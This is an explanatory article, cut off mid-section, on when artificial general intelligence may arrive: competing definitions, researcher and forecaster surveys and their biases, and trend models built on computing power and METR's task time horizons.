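# When artificial general intelligence may arrive, and what AI can do for open problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry

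## What do AGI, a timeline and an open problem mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs that do one thing well, such as playing chess. A timeline, in this field, is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, and forecasters argue most about AGI. Much of the interest in when AGI will arrive comes from science, because a machine as able as the best researchers could work on open problems. An open problem is a precise question that specialists have tried and failed to answer. AI systems have already solved some open problems.

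There is no agreed threshold for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats the term as a family of related concepts. One is the ability to do "most economically valuable work", a phrase from the charter of the AI company OpenAI. Another is a score on tests adapted from human psychology, on which OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 got 57%. Most forecast dates for AGI, though, rely on a small number of more precise definitions.

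### Four working definitions

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish in leading AI journals and at leading conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by AI Impacts, lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey's main milestone is **high-level machine intelligence** (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 round, HLMI was defined as arriving when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical tasks, such as wiring a house. AI Impacts asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

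The same questionnaire has a milestone for jobs, **full automation of labour**. It arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so this ought to be nearly the same event as HLMI, yet the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They point out that only the HLMI question began by assuming that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the labour question also had to think first about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have pictured machines actually taking over the jobs, although the question told them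 to ignore deployment. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment.

The **Longitudinal Expert AI Panel** has a narrower target. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this panel, which regularly polls AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters (people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines the target as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if AI later helps workers improve.

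**Top-expert-dominating AI** also excludes physical work but sets a higher human standard. Ryan Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* (2024) defines it as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks a person could do remotely, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost. The experts in the comparison may use only AI tools that existed by January 2023, because otherwise they could hand every task to the AI being tested, which would then be compared with itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group, has a more concrete test. If the system were placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

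Read strictly, even this definition excludes an AI that could take over an expert's job after a month of learning. An engineer in the chip supply chain, for example, knows things about a particular operation that no AI would know on its first day. Greenblatt has since said that he means an AI one would prefer to any human expert, setting aside such narrow, job-specific experience.

Suppose a company sells a system that runs only on computers. It beats the 90th-percentile professional on 93% of the useful tasks in every desk job, and it costs three times as much as a person. Later the company builds a stronger version, which beats the best specialists at virtually everything they could do remotely and works twice as fast at the same price. The company keeps this version for its own research.

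| Definition | The system on sale | The stronger system, kept in-house |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Fails: no physical work, and dearer than people | Fails for the same reasons |
| Full automation of labour | Fails: cannot replace electricians or surgeons | Fails for the same reason |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Passes | Fails: not commercially available |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Fails: the best specialists still beat it | Passes |

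Forecasting websites need criteria that an outsider can check, which makes their definitions odd in a different way. The best-known AGI question on Metaculus, a site that pools predictions from the public, uses a four-part test that includes robotic manipulation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers the test too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind, and too loose because it leaves out long projects and new scientific insight. A system could therefore pass the test and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

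A date also depends on whether the forecaster means when a capability exists, when it is used, or when it has effects. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to show up across the sector. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so electricity is a poor guide to how long the effects of AGI would take. The panel's question is when more than half of the panellists will *agree* that AGI exists, which adds another delay. The system on sale in the example meets the panel's definition from its first day on the market, but most panellists might need months of evidence to accept that.

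### How to read a timeline

A forecast such as "AGI by 2040" is usually based on a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. The curve never falls, but it need not reach 100%, because the forecaster may see some chance that AGI never arrives. The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, when AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

The median alone can mislead because these curves are usually lopsided. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast when an AI would be able to replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. He gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, so his median is five years after his 10% point but more than fifty years before his 90% point. Reporting only "2032" leaves out a real chance that such an AI arrives within two years, or that it takes decades.

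Many published dates are also conditional: they hold only if something else happens. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in two steps. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *If* that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To get the plain probability for a given year, one multiplies:

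P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050, given that it comes before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, rather than in 2050. This is rough, since the median answers to the two steps may come from different people, but it shows how a headline of "AGI by 2050" can leave out a one-in-five chance of no AGI this century.

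A forecast can also depend on what governments do. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which uses "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI, forecasts what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows it. Someone who accepts those forecasts but thinks a government slowdown is likely should expect later dates than the update gives.

A group forecast also requires combining individual answers. Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and can trail off far into the future. The result depends a good deal on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents got fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while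 the other half got fixed years and supplied the probabilities. For HLMI, the median was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. The published figure weights the two methods equally, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

An averaged curve also mixes each forecaster's own uncertainty with the disagreement between forecasters. A hundred forecasters who are all unsure can produce much the same average as fifty who say "soon" and fifty who say "never". AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, therefore draws a shaded band around the average that contains the middle half of the individual curves.

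### Language models, reinforcement learning and agents

The systems behind nearly all of these forecasts grew out of the large language model. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes such a model as taking a fragment of text and predicting what is likely to come next. It is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. Developers give it an enormous quantity of text, and each time it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting model contains a great deal of information about language and the world but has not yet been trained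 to be useful.

Much of that practice comes from reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, and the training process scores it and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can reflect what human raters prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a computer instead checks the result, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. This suits mathematics and programming, where a machine can mark millions of attempts without human readers. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, a "chain of thought", and to use more computing power on harder questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links the gains in mathematics, coding and science during 2025 largely to these "reasoning systems".

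An AI agent is a model with tools and a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as an AI that can plan, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent may create files, use the web or hand parts of the job to other agents. The software that connects the model to its tools and memory is called scaffolding. A language model without scaffolding can only write a reply when asked about a conjecture, while an agent can look up earlier papers, write and run a program that searches for counterexamples, use error messages to fix bugs, and keep working overnight.

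### Three kinds of open problem

All four definitions of AGI compare the machine with people. Solving an open problem is a different sort of test, because people have not yet done it. An AI could equal the best mathematicians in every respect and still fail to settle a famous conjecture. A system built for one branch of mathematics might settle it but be unable to do other work, such as tax law. The researchers in the 2023 survey seem to have partly recognized this difference, since they put HLMI, which covers "every task", about 24 years away and the solution of long-standing mathematical problems 27 years away.

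What it takes to close a problem varies from one science to another, and cases that are already closed show this best.

In mathematics, a proof settles a question. The Poincaré conjecture, from 1904, says roughly that any finite three-dimensional space without an edge, in which every loop can shrink to a point, can be deformed into a three-dimensional sphere. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with $1 million for each solution. Grigori Perelman posted a proof in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians spent about three years checking it. A single counterexample would also have settled the question. No experiment was needed, and computers can also check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean.

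A theory in physics has to fit measurements, which can take a long time to get. From the late 1960s, a detector in a South Dakota gold mine caught only about a third as many neutrinos, which are nearly massless particles, as the model of the Sun predicted. Either that model or the accepted account of neutrinos could have been wrong. By the end of the decade, theorists had correctly suggested that neutrinos change from one type to another on their way from the Sun. But this remained one of several possible explanations until 2001 and 2002, when a Canadian observatory that could detect every type found that the total matched the solar model. Physicists in 1970 could not have made that count without such a detector, however intelligent they were.

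Chemistry asks for a molecule, material or method that works in the laboratory. By 1900 chemists could easily write down the reaction that turns nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia, the starting point for artificial fertiliser:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Chemists lacked a way to make nitrogen and hydrogen react to form ammonia at a useful rate. Fritz Haber did it in the laboratory in 1909, using high pressure and the rare metal osmium as the catalyst, the substance that speeds up the reaction. Osmium was far too scarce for industry, so Alwin Mittasch and his team at the chemical company BASF ran thousands of tests before settling on a cheap catalyst based on iron. AI can shorten the list of things to try. Researchers have already used it to design new proteins for medicine, but they still had to make the proteins in a laboratory to find out whether the designs worked.

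## When do surveyed researchers and forecasters expect AGI?

Most groups that have given dates for AGI put the chance of its arrival at 50% by some year between the early 2030s and the late 2050s. The date depends heavily on who answers and how the milestone is worded, and one wording pushes it past 2100. All of these groups answered before the autumn of 2026, when AI advanced faster than most forecasters had expected.

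### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported one of the first systematic surveys of AGI forecasts in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, they asked 170 people, most of them participants in two conferences, when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

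AI Impacts sets a much higher standard with its main milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. In 2016, the project surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. In 2022, the combined forecast of 738 researchers from the same two conferences put that date at 2060. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals, and the date dropped to 2047. The date for a 10% chance moved much less between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2029 to 2027.

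OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two rounds, which probably explains much of the thirteen-year drop. The wider pool of respondents probably contributed little, since Grace and colleagues found that the extra conferences and journals had no notable effect on opinion. But forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks included in both rounds, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. Researchers already expected most of these tasks within about a decade, so the dates had little room to fall. Even so, the contrast suggests that respondents base their HLMI dates more on a general impression of AI than on a count of the abilities still missing.

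AI Impacts ran the next round of its survey in December 2024, with 1,580 researchers, and published it in 2026. It summed up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The respondents were still cautious about mathematics, with a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

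### Who replies

For the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% responded. Published criticism, such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, has focused on the findings about human extinction. But if people with strong views about AI were more likely to respond, that would also distort the forecast dates.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers sceptics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, arguing that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey sent to this many people. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but rates tend to fall as invitation lists grow, and the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people is around 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, had a 4% response rate. To attract people without strong opinions, AI Impacts paid respondents, sent many reminders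 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because they disliked the questions.

This deals well with people who dropped out, but less well with the 85% who never took part. AI Impacts can look up where those researchers studied, for example, but not what they think about AI. People who were undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and those who replied expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for this would make little difference. If half of the invited researchers had studied in Asia, they would make up about 42% of respondents, and restoring the missing eight percentage points would make the average forecast roughly 0.08 × 11 ≈ 0.9 years earlier.

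Grace's best evidence against a skewed sample comes from the answers about risk. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, 5%, as the whole group. This makes it hard to attribute the extinction figure to worried activists. But researchers who expect rapid progress may still have been more willing to answer a survey about AI progress.

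### From individual answers to one curve

AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves, but the raw answers are easier to interpret. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, reported the median answers to each form of the question. The first three rows below come from the respondents who gave years, and the last three from those who gave probabilities.

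| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (labour) | 50% | 10% |

The table shows an even chance of HLMI within 20 years for respondents given one form and within 40 years for those given the other. AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, so the two groups' answers should be similar.

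The two columns differ even more, as do the published dates of 2047 and 2116. The later date was 2164 in the previous year's survey. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, so it isn't peculiar to one sample.

Having to name a job likely to be among the last automated can't fully explain why respondents gave later dates on the labour question, because answers about a single job show the same pattern. 80,000 Hours reports that the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. HLMI should be less likely than that, since a machine that does every task better than people can also do AI research. Yet the median answers for HLMI by the same years were 10% and 30%. Researchers seem to give later dates whenever they think about jobs instead of tasks, even when the job is their own.

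Combining the answers into one curve requires further choices. AI Impacts used gamma curves, which have only two adjustable parameters and so usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers showed 99.98%. Adamczewski found that such misfits make little difference to the group's result; the method of averaging matters much more.

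Suppose five researchers give chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 95% that machines will be able to do every job by 2060. The mean is about 33%, but the median is 5%. The published curves use the mean, so a confident minority raises the probability in the early years. In later years a sceptical minority holds it down. A median curve starts lower and finishes higher. (Averaging the years themselves would be hopeless. A few respondents typed such enormous numbers that the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI comes to about 457,000 years.)

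Adamczewski pooled the questions about tasks and jobs and took the median. His curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. With the original method, the curve for HLMI alone reaches those levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110, while the curve for full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and only moderate confidence in pooling the two questions, so 2073 is another reasonable reading of the same answers, not a correction of 2047. He also found that reports of the survey have quoted the HLMI date far more often than the later date for full automation.

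The researchers disagreed more than a single date can show. In the pooled data, the middle half of them gave chances between 1% and 60% for 2048. On full automation by 2080 or 2100, many gave a chance close to zero and many others were close to certain. The average date of 2116 therefore falls between two groups, and few people in either would have chosen it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

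The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in the panel's eighth wave. The experts' median answers were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median arrival year of 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

To find the year in which the overall chance reaches 50%, one first needs the conditional probability *p* that gives a half when multiplied by 0.8:

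0.8 × p = 0.5, so p = 0.625

The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. They gave the condition itself an 80% chance, so their unconditional probability of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. If the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens in 2057 or 2058, about seven years later than the headline figure of 2050. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, and their conditional median was 2047, so their unconditional probability of AGI by 2047 is about 40%.

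These calculations treat the group's medians as if one person had given them, and that can mislead. Imagine a panel of three:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panellist | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Second panellist | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Third panellist | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, as with the real panel, but the median of the three panellists' overall forecasts is 50%. With other numbers, multiplying the medians could give too high a figure instead. Finding out whether the real experts' median is nearer 2050 or 2060 would require their individual answers.

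Questions about what panellists will agree on are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, after readers found an error in how the institute had presented an earlier question about the panel's own future judgement. The share of panellists expected to choose an answer is different from the probability that the answer is right. If every panellist expects 30% of the panel to call progress "rapid", they may all be nearly sure that rapid progress won't happen. The AGI question avoids this confusion by asking for the chance that a majority agrees.

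In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the institute asked the panellists to forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts are modest given how much AI improved in those nine months, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast.

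The experts' answers on impact seem inconsistent with their AGI dates. On average, they give a 35% chance of a level 9 or 10 impact by 2040, while their median AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may arise because a confident minority raises an average more than a median. Some panellists may also think that systems well short of the AGI definition could change society as much as farming did.

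### Metaculus and other forecasting groups

Metaculus gives a much earlier date. Its best-known AGI question requires one system to meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour test in which expert judges, using text, images and sound, try to tell it from a person.
- It assembles a complicated model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic equipment.
- It averages at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%.
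- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

In February 2026, forecasters on the site gave a 25% chance of this by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours, which counted nearly 2,000 responses. In 2020, their median forecast was 50 years away. But both of the February 2026 dates were two years later than those forecast a year earlier.

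The gap between 2033 and the researchers' 2047 is partly due to different definitions. The forecasters' definition includes a robot that can build a model car, which is a much easier goal than the researchers' machines that do every physical task more cheaply than people. The gap is also partly due to timing, because the researchers answered earlier, in 2023. Self-selection may contribute too, since forecasters choose which Metaculus questions to answer, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the AGI question attracts people unusually interested in AI.

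Two older forecasts show how much the choice of forecasters may matter. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters with no special knowledge of AI gave a 25% chance that a system would meet the Metaculus conditions by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. Both groups used the same definition, so wording can't explain the gap of nearly two decades. The launch of ChatGPT between the two forecasts explains some of the gap, since Samotsvety had given later dates in 2022. The rest could be because Samotsvety's members knew more about AI, or because people who expect AI to matter are more likely to study it.

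The same ambiguity affects newer surveys. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the survey. Among the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. Over half of the staff, but 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Anthropic's employees see new systems before the public does, and many do work that suits AI. They have also chosen to work for a company whose business depends on rapid progress.

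Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues find this significant because they regard the methods as independent, but the people behind them all saw the same product launches and could read one another's predictions, which limits that independence. The shared shift is good evidence that AI has progressed faster than people used to expect, but weaker evidence for any particular year.

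### How old the dates are

The table gives the year in which each group's forecast reaches 50%.

| Group | When they answered | Milestone | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–2013 | Most professions, at the level of a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI researchers | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
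| AI researchers | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | Four-part test | 2033 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 or 2058 overall |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | 2047 if before 2100 |

By October 2026, Todd recounts, AI systems had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Everyone in the table answered before this happened, as did the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024. The panel's shorter-range forecasts were already starting to look slow during the eighth wave. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR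 published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

After ChatGPT appeared, researchers brought their HLMI date forward by thirteen years, so a new survey would probably produce earlier dates again. The size of the change is harder to guess, because most panellists revised their views of AI's impact so little between 2025 and 2026. Some individual forecasters have moved much further. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They mean, roughly, an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. That is a narrower milestone than AGI, and these forecasters were already known for expecting it early. But in August even the most bullish of them gave it only an even chance of arriving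 before 2029.

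## What dates do trend models give?

Forecasters can also calculate a date from a trend, instead of asking people to name one. The best-known trend model comes from the AI Futures Project. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland used it, along with their own judgement, to forecast when AI could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030.

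To build such a model, a forecaster chooses a quantity that grows as AI improves, measures how fast it has been growing, and decides what level would count as the milestone. If the quantity keeps doubling at a steady rate, a short formula gives the wait:

wait = doubling time × log₂(milestone level ÷ present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. A quantity that stands at 10 and has to reach 80 must double three times, which takes eighteen months if each doubling takes six. Growth may not stay this steady, so the forecaster also has to decide whether the doublings will speed up or slow down, and that choice can move the date by decades.

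### Cotra's model of computing power

The first influential trend model was based on trends in computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No such AI existed to measure, so she based her estimates on biology. One of the lowest used the roughly 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The highest used the roughly 10⁴¹ operations performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She assigned probabilities to these and several estimates in between, then projected how much computation developers could afford as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

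The estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the date depended heavily on the weight given to each one, and no experiment could settle what those weights should be. Models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues. But computing power is only an input to AI, and newer models start from what AI systems can do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

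In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025), a team at METR, proposed the measure that most of these newer models use, the time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. The human time serves only as a measure of difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

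METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

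Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. Each task has to be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault.

METR runs the AI six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

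P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ˢ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the AI's 50% horizon, and *s* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *s* is 1, the AI has a 50% chance of success on a 12-hour task, 20% on a 48-hour task and 80% on a 3-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 3 hours.

The curve averages over tasks that differ a good deal. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

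### How fast the horizon has grown

The 50% horizon rose from a few minutes to about half a day in three years:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
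| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four results come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision that expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR published in May 2026 is for a later model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

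The doubling time depends on the start date chosen. METR found 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR rounds the first figure to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With the older task set, it was 165 days since 2023, rather than 131.

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, used this trend to forecast the 50% horizon at the end of the year. The long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours, which she raised to 24 in case the recent, faster rate continued. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative.

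### From three hours to a working year

A simple extrapolation can start from the May 2026 figure of 3.1 hours at 80% reliability. Suppose that an AI could replace a company's programmers once its 80% horizon reached one working year, or about 2,000 hours:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 9.3 doublings

This takes about 37 months at four months per doubling and 65 months at seven. The table also includes the fastest rate METR measured and two cases in which the doubling time starts at four months and then changes.

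| Doubling time | Wait from May 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 65 months | Late 2031 |
| 4 months | 37 months | Mid-2029 |
| 89 days | 27 months | August 2028 |
| 4 months at first, each 10% longer than the last | 57 months | Early 2031 |
| 4 months at first, each 10% shorter than the last | 25 months | Mid-2028 |

The last row happens to match Kokotajlo's April median. Oddly, it also implies that the horizon would become infinite in September 2029, because the doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and even an endless series of them adds up to only 40 months.

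An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. Doublings might also get easier as the horizon grows. An AI that can carry out a one-year project already has most of the planning and self-correction that a two-year project needs, whereas going from one minute to two hours may demand many new skills. But there was little evidence of such accelerating growth when METR introduced the measure. METR found that, for models released up to March 2025, a steady exponential fitted the data much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

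### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model adds two kinds of acceleration to this arithmetic. Its central quantity is "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in software. An algorithm that gives the same ability with half the computing power doubles effective compute. The model's first version, from December 2025, used the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute would be enough to automate coding.

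The horizon can start doubling faster for two reasons. Each doubling may take a smaller increase in effective compute than the last, which the model represents with a doubling difficulty growth factor below 1. And as AI does more of the coding and research at AI companies, software improves faster, which speeds up the growth of effective compute. Either can bring the date forward even if today's doubling time is exactly as measured.

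The model's first milestone is the **automated coder**, an AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestones are the superhuman AI researcher, top-expert-dominating AI and finally **superintelligence**, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

After coding is automated, progress in the model depends largely on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Each author supplies a range of values for every uncertain parameter, and the model runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. The authors then adjust the resulting dates for anything they think the model leaves out.

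In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. They had switched to METR's revised tasks and added results for new models, including Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland chose 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

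Kokotajlo's last two changes shorten the forecast by 23 months, even without any acceleration. Going from 3.1 hours to three working years takes 10.9 doublings, or 60 months at 5.5 months each. Going from 3.1 hours to one working year takes 37 months at four months per doubling. About nine of the 23 months saved come from the lower threshold, and the rest come from the faster rate.

### Is the threshold arbitrary?

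An impression of one new model is a weak basis for cutting a threshold by two-thirds. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project conceded that it didn't know what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It also acknowledged that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, which can lead to vastly different dates.

According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), changing the doubling difficulty growth factor alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine that parameter, and that rough estimates of how much AI speeds up developers would give a narrower range of dates.

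The August version of the AI Futures Model gives the most weight to just such a measure, **coding uplift**, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The simple version of the method then takes one line:

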